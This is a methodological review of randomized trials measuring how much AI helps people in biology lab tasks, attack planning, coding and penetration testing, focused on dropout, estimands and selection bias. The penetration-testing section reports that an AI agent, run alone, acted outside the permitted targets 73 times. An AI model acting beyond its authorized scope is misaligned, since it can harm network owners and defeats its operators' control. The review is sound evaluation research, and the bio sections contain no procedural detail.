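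Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of passing cell culture. Analysts could have used these scores to narrow the bounds or to weight the people who stayed, but the researchers gave the test at the end of the study, when only 127 people took it. They collected the other baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants knew their arms. Giving the test and surveys before random assignment would have taken little effort and provided information about almost everyone who later left.

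A different calculation estimates the range of possible effects if all 153 people had met the attendance rule. Of those who fell short, 11 in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm had not passed cell culture. If full attendance would have led all 10 controls but none of the 11 AI participants to pass, the AI arm's pass rate would be 0.4 percentage points higher than the control arm's. If it would have led all 11 AI participants but none of the 10 controls to pass, the difference would be 28 points. Dropout alone therefore could not have reversed the sign of the estimate, provided that full attendance would not have changed anyone else's result. Chance still could have, since the interval for the as-assigned comparison includes small negative effects.

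### How much sooner participants succeeded

For time to success, the researchers used a hypothetical strategy. They censored participants when an intercurrent event occurred, which assumes that those who left had the same prospects as those still working. On cell culture, participants with AI succeeded about six days earlier (P = 0.02). This third result for the task estimates the effect of AI if nobody had left, whereas the 13.6-point difference describes the trial as it happened.

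The six days come from a restricted mean, the average number of days until success when anyone who has not succeeded by day 53 counts as 53. The averages were 39.3 days without AI and 33.3 with it. A gap can arise because people succeed sooner or because more of them succeed by day 53. If everyone who passed in either arm had done so on day 30, the trial's overall pass rates would give averages of about 40.3 days without AI and 37.2 with it, a gap of three days with no difference in speed. The result is consistent with faster work, but "six days earlier" exaggerates how much faster the successful participants were.

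Participants also chose which task to work on. Someone who prioritized cell culture would pass it earlier but might make less progress on molecular cloning. The researchers acknowledge this and interpret the times as a measure of how efficiently people handled the whole set of tasks. For the full core sequence, the restricted mean times differed by only 0.11 days.

The researchers write that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", citing the time and the number of attempts needed. The as-assigned comparison of success rates also favors AI access but does not establish an improvement on its own. Together, the analyses make some benefit on this task likely, but they do not show whether it was closer to 2 points or 25.

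### Attempts, AI use and locked tasks

Several of the trial's other comparisons include only people selected by something that happened after assignment. For example, the median number of attempts needed to pass covers only people who eventually passed. For cell culture, it was three with AI and four without it. For the warm-up exercise, it was five with AI and eight without it.

If AI never prevented anyone from passing cell culture, about a fifth of those who passed with AI would have failed without it. The controls who passed include no such people, which biases a comparison of the number of attempts among those who passed. These additional passers probably found the task hard and needed several attempts, in which case the comparison understates how much AI reduced the number of attempts for people who would have passed anyway. If they were instead people who would have given up after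 one bad attempt without AI but passed on the next with it, the comparison could overstate that reduction.

Taking the median number of attempts over everyone assigned would avoid the selection that comes from counting only people who passed. Analysts can treat those who never passed as having needed more attempts than anyone who did. More than half of each arm passed, so the median is defined in both. It falls at about the 73rd percentile of attempts among those who passed with AI and about the 90th among those who passed without it. This median combines success with efficiency, but the comparison is still between the groups that random assignment created.

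The researchers also examined whether heavier users of AI did better. Within the AI arm, one standard deviation more tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of passing cell culture (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73, P = 0.34). The number of images uploaded showed no association either. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more AI use leads to more success.

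The data are too weak to support that interpretation. Starting from the arm's average pass rate of 69%, the interval runs from a fall to 61% to a rise to 86%, so it includes a large benefit. The trial did not randomize how much participants used AI, and a participant whose cells keep dying has more to ask about than one whose cells are thriving, which would make heavy use look less helpful than it was. Success can also change later use, because someone who passes early may move on to a task that needs more or fewer prompts. Total image uploads are also a problem because people who left early had less time to make them.

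A better test would randomly give some people in the AI arm more training or regular reminders to use the tools, then compare everyone in that group with everyone else in the arm. This would show whether encouraging use improves results, which is relevant to the view that novices underuse AI. The four-hour course can't show this because every participant took it.

Contamination and complete non-use were rare and probably changed the cell culture result little. All but two people in the AI arm opened the tools. In the control arm's exit survey, two people said they had used AI once and two said they had used it occasionally. Another seven had withdrawn consent or been lost to follow-up and did not answer. If any use counts as compliance, the estimated effect among compliers is 14.7 points, compared with the original difference of 13.6. It would be 16.4 if all seven missing controls had also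 used AI. Both estimates count a single question the same as eight weeks of access, so they probably correct too much for the reported use. Unreported use among the other 65 controls would mean a larger correction is needed.

Some tasks were also closed to people who had not passed an earlier one. Participants had to reach a lower standard on the warm-up before starting cell culture or cloning, but after ten days the researchers let everyone start. This rule was sensible because it delayed weak participants without removing them. Virus production had no such exception, and only people who had passed cell culture could attempt it.

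Among everyone assigned, 14 of 77 people produced the virus with AI (18.2%) and 9 of 76 without it (11.8%), a difference of 6.3 percentage points. Among those who had passed cell culture, 14 of 53 produced it with AI (26.4%) and 9 of 42 without it (21.4%), a difference of 5 points. The second comparison has the same selection problem as the earlier two-step example, so it could hide some of AI's benefit at this stage.

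The analysis of partial progress avoids this problem by counting everyone, including people who never began. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of them. This pattern supports a modest benefit, but it is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the steps before it. The first step of each task was a participant's own report of having started, which AI could affect by making people more willing to begin. An estimate of what would happen after a release should include that effect, but the later steps are more informative about an attacker who would begin anyway.

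### Help from experts in the Los Alamos pilot

In a much smaller trial, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. The task was to make bacteria produce a particular protein. It took three days, and participants passed or failed each day.

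No one appears to have dropped out, and all six people who failed their first attempt tried again. Getting stuck is the event that affects the estimand, because an expert then offered help, for instance with writing another prompt or planning a second attempt. This resembles rescue medication in a drug trial. If control participants got stuck more often, they received more help, and the comparison would understate what AI adds for someone with no expert to ask. The paper does not report how often each arm received help. Because of this help, Romero-Severson and colleagues caution against taking the control arm's fairly high success at face value.

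The results also depend on what counts as success. On the first attempt, three of five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If success requires laboratory confirmation of the protein, as the methods specify, those totals fall to three and two. The second attempts also differed, because two control participants resumed on day two while the other four people started again from day one.

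For the second and third days, the paper gives success rates only among people who had passed the day before. The day-two rates were 25% without AI (one of four) and 60% with it (three of five). The distortion from this restriction is small here compared with the uncertainty from having only ten people. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that later trials divide the task into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one, which would solve the problem.

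They also suggest basing the sample size on persistence. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they propose a treatment group of at least 100, reasoning that the trial should detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But an attacker's chance of giving up is not the same as a participant's chance of succeeding. Even if success did occur 1% of the time, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one success, and it could not show whether AI had caused that success.

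### Stopping rules in the Scale AI and SecureBio study

Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues, of the company Scale AI and the research group SecureBio, solved biology problems on computers. In the randomized part, the researchers assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to a condition and a coding task, and most did just one task. In the non-randomized part, ten people without such backgrounds worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI.

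Alternation has the same strengths and weaknesses as randomizing tasks, but it is also predictable. A participant can know before starting a task that she won't have AI for it, which makes the task easier to put off.

The trial handled unfinished work better than most trials do. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they judged that they had made no real progress since their last submission. They then submitted a final answer, so even those who gave up could be graded.

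The outcome was the quality of a person's answer when they chose to stop. If AI kept people working longer, the reported uplift includes its effect on persistence. Participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep trying when they struggled. Analysts can partly check the effect of persistence by using the checkpoints to compare the two conditions after equal time. Zhang and colleagues found that scores without AI stayed largely flat over time on most of the question sets, while scores with AI rose. More time would therefore probably not have helped the control group much, though the people who stopped early might have differed from those who continued.

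The methods section doesn't report how many people left the study or how many tasks went unsubmitted, but it does describe other departures from the plan. Participants found some of the questions and their answers posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of the affected sets. They logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They added Claude Opus 4 halfway through, and 11% of participants used it.

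The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were about four times as accurate, is an odds ratio. The adjusted accuracies were about 5% without AI and 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. That effect is still far larger than any in the Active Site trial. Unrecorded dropout could explain only part of the difference between the two studies' results unless it was both heavy and very uneven. A more likely explanation is that this study used written problems and the Active Site trial used bench work.

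### Returning for a second day

In their July 2026 study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues divided 527 non-experts into three groups. A crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. The other two groups planned for only one day, the control-only group without the model and the treatment-only group with it. To estimate generative uplift, they compared the treatment-only plans with all the first-day plans written without the model.

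The risk of selection bias in this comparison depends on how people were placed in each group. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average before planning began. If scheduling or availability decided who joined the two-day group, its members might have been more committed than people who came for one day. Since their plans make up part of the control data, the estimated uplift would then be too small. People who knew they would get the model on the second day might also have held back on the first, which would make the estimate too large. The control-only group provides a check on this second problem because its members had no second day to wait for. If the crossover group did not hold back, the two groups' first-day scores should match.

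Dropout is mainly a problem for the revisionist estimate, which compares the crossover group's average scores on the two days. Suppose eight people write plans that score 50 points and two write plans that score 20, so the first-day average is 44. If the two weakest don't return and the others change nothing, the second-day average is 50, and the model seems to have added 6 points. Comparing each revised plan with the same person's first plan removes this error, but the result then applies only to people who came back, who may be more persistent than the rest.

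### Developers' own trials

AI developers' trials have often been so small that one participant dropping out could affect the results. Zhang and colleagues summarize the results and limitations of Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, but do not report how many participants dropped out.

A hypothetical trial shows how sensitive such results are to dropout. Eight people are graded in each arm, and the average score is 60 points in the AI arm and 24 in the control arm, a ratio of 2.5. One more person in each arm started the trial but left before grading. If the control participant who left would have scored 60 and the AI participant zero, including them would change the averages to 53 in the AI arm and 28 in the control arm, and the ratio would fall to 1.9. If their scores were swapped, the ratio would rise to about 2.8. A developer with a threshold in that range would need to know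 what happened to the two people who left. Reporting how many people were assigned and graded in each arm would add only one line to a model's safety report.

The table sets out how the main trials handled these events and which effect each method implies.

| Trial and analysis | Event | Handling | Implied estimand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial, main outcome | Leaving or missing sessions | Everyone counted as assigned, with credit for tasks already passed | Treatment policy effect on success within the study |
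| Active Site trial, per-protocol set | Leaving or missing sessions | Exclusion below 35 of 39 sessions, unless all tasks passed | Effect among always-stayers, if AI did not affect who attended |
| Active Site trial, time to success | Leaving | Censoring | Hypothetical effect if nobody left |
| Active Site trial, control arm | Using AI | Kept in the main analysis; four people excluded in a check | Treatment policy effect, slightly diluted |
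| Active Site trial, attempts needed | Never passing the task | Left out of the medians | No clear causal effect, because AI can change who passes |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Getting stuck | Help from an expert | Effect of AI when expert help is available |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, later days | Failing the day before | Left out of that day's success rate | No clear causal effect, because AI can change who reaches the day |
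| Zhang and colleagues | Giving up on a question | Final answer graded | Treatment policy effect, including any effect on persistence |
| Gupta and colleagues, revised plans | Not returning for the second day | No revised plan to grade | Change among people who returned, including the benefit of extra time |

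## How the coding trials handled refusals, unfinished tasks and uneven effort

Coding trials are relevant to a different safety concern from the biology trials, which is that AI may speed up the development of more capable AI. AI research involves a lot of programming, so if models make programmers faster, companies may build the next models sooner, and those models may make programmers faster again. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave this feedback loop as a reason for their trial when they recruited programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

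There is some evidence of such acceleration. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing company data and interviewing staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Because this kind of assessment has no control group, the assessors have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed at the company. A randomized trial avoids that problem if programmers are willing to work without AI when asked.

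For this question, researchers want to know the total effect of AI on people who use it as they please, including any change in how hard they work. They also want to know this effect for heavy users, since AI companies employ many of them, but heavy users are the least likely to join a trial that takes their AI away.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, averaging about two hours per task.

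Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now long out of date.

The estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of time:

log(time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

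The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1. Becker and colleagues included the forecasts because they predict completion times well, which makes the estimate more precise. The forecasts also account for a chance difference in difficulty. Programmers forecast that, without AI, the AI tasks would take 116 minutes on average and the other tasks 106. An unadjusted comparison of average times gives a 34% slowdown. Adjusting for the forecasts is safe because the programmers made them before the coin flip.

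The trial estimated the effect of permission to use AI, a treatment policy effect. Programmers could use AI as much or as little as they liked on tasks where it was allowed. They prompted no model in about 16% of the 44 usable, labeled screen recordings of those tasks. In 54 recordings of AI-forbidden tasks, the researchers found three cases of AI use, at least one of them apparently accidental. The main estimate appears to keep all such tasks in their assigned condition. Scaling the effect by the difference in AI use between conditions, to estimate the effect among compliers, would raise the slowdown from 19% to about 25%. That probably corrects too much, because programmers had AI autocomplete on most of the allowed tasks, including some on which they never prompted a model.

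Some finished tasks also lacked a complete revision time. Other contributors normally review a change before it enters the project, and the programmer may then have to revise it. For 27 tasks, this review had not happened by the end of the study, so Becker and colleagues filled in the average revision time for the task's condition, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. They also tried an extreme alternative, assigning an hour of revision to one condition's unreviewed tasks and none to the other's. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%, so the missing times make little difference to the result.

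Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem. Programmers had promised to complete every task they submitted, but failed to complete seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks. They deliberately dropped another 24, including 11 that proved too hard, five that had become irrelevant and three that someone else had done. None of these 37 tasks has a completion time, and the main estimate excludes them.

### How abandoned tasks distort the average

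A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the results. Each condition has five short tasks and five long ones, and AI cuts the time by half on short tasks and by a fifth on long ones.

| | With AI | Without AI, all finished | Without AI, three long tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 5 at 1 hour | 5 at 2 hours | 5 at 2 hours |
| Long tasks | 5 at 8 hours | 5 at 10 hours | 2 at 10 hours |
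| Average per finished task | 4.5 hours | 6 hours | 4.29 hours |

If programmers finish every task, AI saves 25% of their time. If they abandon three long tasks in the no-AI condition, the tasks they finish there average 4.29 hours, and AI appears to make work 5% slower. This happens even though no programmer has left the trial and every recorded time is correct.

Forecasts can correct the estimate in this example. Comparing short tasks with short tasks and long tasks with long tasks recovers the true savings, and applying those savings to the original mix of tasks gives 25% again. But forecasts can't account for tasks that turn out harder than expected. Suppose the programmers forecast ten hours for each of the five long tasks, but without AI two would really take 4 hours each and three would take 14. With AI, they would take 3.2 and 11.2 hours. If the programmers abandon the three 14-hour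 tasks when they can't use AI, the long tasks they finish average 4 hours without AI and 8 with it. AI then seems to double the time for tasks with identical forecasts, although it saves a fifth of the time on each one.

A median over all assigned tasks avoids some of this. If analysts count each abandoned task as longer than any finished one, the median in the table's example is 6 hours without AI and 4.5 with it, whether or not the programmers abandon the three long tasks. This relies on the abandoned tasks being among the longest, which is likely for tasks that proved too hard but not for tasks that a colleague finished first.

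In the early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues asked programmers about the tasks they had deliberately dropped, reviewed those tasks themselves and concluded that the reasons were unrelated to the condition. However, their dropout analysis does not divide the 24 tasks by condition. If all 24 had been no-AI tasks, the original assignment would have been 142 AI tasks and 141 no-AI tasks, almost exactly the expected even split. The uneven split among finished tasks could also be due to chance (P = 0.10), so it only weakly suggests that programmers dropped more no-AI tasks.

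In a rough tipping-point calculation, the 19% slowdown would disappear if all 24 dropped tasks had been no-AI tasks and would have taken, on average, about 2.6 times as long as finished no-AI tasks with the same forecast. That seems possible for the 11 tasks that were too hard, but less so for all 24. Dropped tasks could therefore have inflated the slowdown, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

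Becker and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only programmers who had none of the 13 broken commitments, and found a 21% slowdown. This check is subject to the same bias it was meant to remove. For example, a programmer might fail to finish one hard task if she had to do it without AI. If that task is randomly assigned to AI, she finishes everything and stays in the analysis; otherwise, the analysis excludes her. Hard tasks are therefore more common in the AI condition among the programmers who remain.

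### Ease, waiting and expanding tasks

The time a task takes also depends on how hard someone works. Becker and colleagues paid $150 an hour and offered no bonus for finishing tasks, because a bonus might have led programmers to split tasks up or lower their standards. Hourly pay avoids that problem but gives programmers no incentive to work quickly.

Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. The recordings also showed somewhat more idle time when AI was allowed. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes a Cursor setting that rings a bell when the AI has finished, and expects it to recover a lot of the AI's benefit. Part of the 19% slowdown may reflect an easier pace of work. That part still counts toward the total effect, but researchers under pressure at an AI company might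 use the same tools with less idling.

The tasks may also have grown when programmers could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with it, although the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.16), and some reported adding work they would not have bothered with otherwise. But those who reported this were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against larger tasks as the explanation for the slowdown.

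The result could also be specific to the setting. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyzes the trial on the assumption that effects vary between studies as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials could find that AI reduces task time by as much as 55% or increases it by as much as 193%, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The range is wide largely because of the assumed variation, which may be too large or too small for programming. But the trial included only 16 experts working on projects they knew well, which limits how well it can predict AI's effect on other programmers.

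### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were already using agents, AI tools that carry out a whole task with little supervision. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, many of them smaller or newer than those in the early-2025 trial. METR again randomized each task individually but reduced pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

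METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% among the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI slowed programmers down. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the published data and found an overall reduction of 6% in time per task.

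METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and could choose the tasks. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

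People decline to join or withhold tasks before randomization, so these refusals do not bias the comparison between conditions. The trial then estimates the effect of AI on work that people are willing to do without AI. This estimand is well defined but of limited use for learning how fast AI research could go.

Programmers finish or abandon tasks after random assignment, so unfinished tasks can bias the estimate even for the work that entered the trial. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to no AI, and one finished none of them, so all of that programmer's recorded times come from the AI condition. If those tasks were unusually long, they make AI look slow. An analysis that only compares tasks done by the same programmer has to exclude this person. METR judged non-completion to be a smaller problem than withholding but does not report completion rates by condition.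 Those rates and the forecasts for the unfinished tasks would show how far the estimate could move.

Working with several agents at once also makes the time spent on a task ambiguous. Suppose a programmer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes reviewing its code. The task took 20 minutes of the programmer's time, but an hour from start to finish. If it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI reduced the time by 60% on the first measure and increased it by 20% on the second.

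The other task may also be in the trial. If the programmer does it without AI but keeps stopping to check on the agent, using AI on one task lengthens the recorded time for the other. This is interference, which random assignment of tasks does not prevent. Measuring everything a programmer finishes in a week would avoid dividing the time between tasks, but METR would then have to randomize weeks or programmers.

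### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

METR argues that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true productivity effect, since the missing programmers and tasks are those for which people expect AI to help most. The early-2025 trial showed that such expectations are poor evidence of the size of the effect, but they do help predict which tasks benefit more. In that trial, AI did not slow programmers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, and it slowed them down more where they had forecast less. TFD found the same pattern in the late-2025 data, with a 12% saving on tasks that programmers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest.

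TFD then made a rough adjustment for selection. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the programmers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble the highest estimates in the data, including a 25% saving for the programmer who benefited most. This gives a saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favored a large effect and does not present the 20% as a best guess. The adjustment could still be too small, because it extrapolates from tasks that people were willing to risk doing without AI.

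METR is somewhat reassured that selection seems to affect a minority of programmers and tasks, which would limit the bias. But a few missing tasks can change the result a great deal if they are long. Suppose a programmer submits 18 two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4%, and withholds two that would each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. The measured saving would be 4%. Over all 20 tasks, AI would reduce the total from 76 hours to about 39, a saving of 49%. A regression on log time gives each task roughly equal weight regardless of length, so even with all 20 tasks the estimated saving would be only about 23%. Researchers therefore need to say whether they want the average saving per task or the saving in total hours.

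The programmer in this example might never have done the 20-hour tasks by hand. If they were worth doing only because of AI, their value to her may be much less than 20 hours of work. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now and uplift in the value of their work. The three can differ substantially when AI changes which tasks people choose. Epoch AI, a research group, makes a similar point about estimates based on code written with AI. Some of that code would not have been worth writing by hand, so the hours it would have taken overstate the gain in productivity.

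Other problems in the late-2025 trial could push the estimate in either direction:

- **Unfinished tasks.** If programmers abandoned long tasks when they couldn't use AI, the trial understates the saving. If they abandoned short, tedious ones, it overstates it.
- **Parallel work.** Counting the whole time an agent runs understates the saving, while counting only the minutes of human attention can overstate it if the agent also disrupts other work.
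- **Quality.** Some programmers said that the finished work differed between conditions, for example in the quality of the code or the amount of testing. Time saved by doing worse work is not a gain in productivity.
- **Pay.** The lower rate probably discouraged some people from joining, and nobody knows whether AI would have helped them more or less than those who did join.

METR's claim is plausible for the average time AI saves across all the work these programmers do, because withholding tasks is common and the direction of the resulting bias is fairly clear. It is less secure for the value of their work. METR judged the direction of the bias, whereas researchers calculate trimming bounds from stated assumptions. Apart from this bias, the estimates are subject to chance, and the interval for the new programmers still includes a 9% slowdown from AI.

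The comparison between the two trials is weaker still. The original 16 programmers took an estimated 19% longer with AI, while the 10 who returned for the second trial took an estimated 18% less time. The tools improved between the trials, but the pay fell and six programmers did not return. Based partly on conversations with participants, METR thinks that AI speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but it calls the second trial's data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

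### Offering an assistant and counting output

In another design, employers have offered an AI assistant to a random group of programmers and counted what everyone produced. Programmers can ignore the offer, so comparing the groups as assigned gives the effect of offering the tool. Analysts can scale that effect by take-up to estimate the effect among compliers.

Counting output also removes the problem of unfinished tasks, since someone who finishes nothing has an output of zero. But the count has to mean the same thing with and without AI. Becker and colleagues cite field experiments by Cui and colleagues in which AI increased the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by 26%, and a randomized trial by Gambacorta and colleagues in which it increased lines of code by 55%. They point out that AI can raise such counts without more work getting done, because programmers may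 write wordier code or divide one change into several. Defining the tasks before randomization prevents this inflation, but makes abandoned tasks a problem.

Both these field studies tested models weaker than GPT-4, so they are mainly of historical interest. The design would also be hard to repeat now. Where most programmers already use AI, offering them access changes little, and a control group without AI would again have to give it up.

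### METR's redesigns and later results

METR proposed six ways to continue the research after the late-2025 trial. The table compares how each would handle the events that caused problems in that trial.

| Approach | What it improves | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people should decline, withhold tasks or abandon them | Long projects don't fit, and heavy users may still refuse |
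| The same fixed task for everyone | Participants can't withhold tasks | The task may not resemble their work, and people may still quit if they can't use AI |
| Randomizing programmers instead of tasks | Less selection of tasks, and parallel work is easier to measure | More programmers may decline, and the estimate is less precise |
| Data on how people already use AI | Nobody has to give up AI | Researchers must estimate how long the work would have taken without it |
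| Questionnaires | Nobody has to give up AI | The answers depend on people's guesses about working without it |
| Testing AI agents on their own | No participants can drop out | The result concerns what agents can do, not how much people gain |

METR has since tried several of these approaches. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the tasks in 5,305 records of seven METR staff working with a coding agent. Comparing those estimates with the actual time spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. In the ICH framework's terms, the whole control arm is missing and a model has imputed it. The factors also probably overstate how much more these people accomplish, because the method covers only tasks they chose to do with AI.

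In a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Programmers in the early-2025 trial misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even after finishing their tasks, so people's estimates of how they would have worked without AI deserve little weight on their own.

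Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses standard economic models to argue from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a weakness it shares with the field experiments that counted code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

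*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheaper design with fixed tasks. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes a person without AI, then hire engineers to do the tasks with the latest AI. Fifty tasks averaging an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model. Nobody would have to work without AI, but any error in the estimated times would carry over into the uplift estimate. Those errors would matter less when comparing two models on the same tasks, because the estimated time without AI cancels out.

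METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training a model) run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

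This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Everyone has AI, so fewer people have a reason to refuse or quit, and participants don't choose their tasks. A participant who stops early may still leave a script whose speed the researchers can measure. The budget of active human time also specifies how to count work with agents, although it leaves out the hours an agent runs unattended.

The pilot has a different estimand, however. It measures how much one model adds to another on one research task, so its result cannot show how much either model adds to working without AI. The factor of 1.8 also depends on when the researchers end the comparison. If the Opus 4.6 group had stopped improving after six hours, the Fable 5 group would have reached the same level only about 1.4 times as fast (6 divided by 4.4), but the comparison at eight hours would still give 1.8. Reporting the time each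 group took to reach several levels of performance would show whether the speed-up depends on when the comparison ends.

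## How the cyber trials handled dropout and departures from assignment

Few randomized trials of AI uplift in cybersecurity are public. Others may exist, because researchers discussed 16 uplift studies across all subjects with Paskov and colleagues and did not expect to publish three of them. Developers also test models without human participants. Anthropic, for example, cites benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym as evidence of Claude Mythos 5.1's cyber abilities.

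The most detailed public trial concerns penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

### The penetration-testing trial

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a trial with 40 participants. The researchers matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing, and randomly assigned one member of each pair to the AI arm, which could use the coding agent Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. The control arm could not use any language model. Each participant had up to eight hours to test a copy of the same network. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own with the same time limit.

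Participants reported the weaknesses they found. Experts checked the evidence and gave each valid finding from 1 point (information with no demonstrated impact) to 8 points (complete control of a target). A participant's score was the sum of these points.

| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
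| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 people | Yes, 73 times |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs (P < 0.001), although the highest individual score, 158, came from someone without AI.

Yu and colleagues do not report how many people withdrew or what happened to the partner of anyone who did. Their "final sample" has 20 people in each arm, and the arms have equal numbers at each level of experience. Dropping or replacing whole pairs would also have produced this balance, so it does not show that everyone stayed.

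They also don't report whether anyone submitted nothing. Everyone in the final sample probably scored above zero, because all 40 people gained a foothold in the outer part of the network and the graph of scores uses a logarithmic scale, which cannot show a zero.

The researchers reported no check for AI use in the control arm. They recorded the screens of the attack machines, and the recordings could reveal a chatbot on those machines but not on a phone. Control participants may have been strongly tempted to use AI, since 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience in a separate survey by the same team had used language models for this work in the past year. Secret use would tend to make the measured benefit of AI smaller. But if control participants normally relied on AI, the ban made them work in an unfamiliar way, which could exaggerate the benefit.

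Yu and colleagues also report little about effort. They counted the AI arm's interventions, which ranged from 8 to 182 per person, but give no measure of effort for the control arm and no hours worked for either arm. Participants received about $150 for completing the study regardless of what they found, so they had a reason to stay but little financial reason to keep trying.

At least one participant stopped testing after accepting the AI agent's assessment that no viable opportunities remained. Another participant received a similar assessment but told the agent to keep looking, and reached the internal network. A treatment policy estimand includes both results as they are, since the advice is part of the effect of having AI. A determined attacker would probably have behaved like the second participant. The first case also makes monotonicity harder to assume, because AI may sometimes cause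 people to stop when they would otherwise have continued.

If the 40 participants include everyone who was assigned, the trial estimates the treatment policy effect of access to this agent on the score after a session of up to eight hours. If some pairs are missing, the estimate applies only to pairs in which both members stayed. A few missing pairs would probably not change the direction of the result. The unadjusted P value would rise above 0.05 only if at least six pairs were missing and the person without AI had done better in all of them.

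### When a matched pair loses a member

Matching participants in pairs makes a small trial more precise but complicates dropout. If one member of a pair leaves, an analyst comparing partners has to drop the other too. The analyst can instead ignore the pairing and compare the two groups' averages among everyone who remains, but this loses some of the precision from matching.

Suppose a trial has 20 pairs matched on experience. In each arm, 14 people would score 40 points and six would struggle and score 10, with or without AI. AI therefore has no effect on scores, and the average in both arms is 31. Three strugglers in the control arm then quit, though they would have stayed with AI. Experience does not predict who struggles, and only one of the three who quit was paired with another struggler.

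| Analysis | People with AI | Average with AI | People without AI | Average without AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if nobody had quit | 20 | 31 | 20 | 31 | 0 |
| Break the three pairs | 20 | 31 | 17 | 34.7 | −3.7 |
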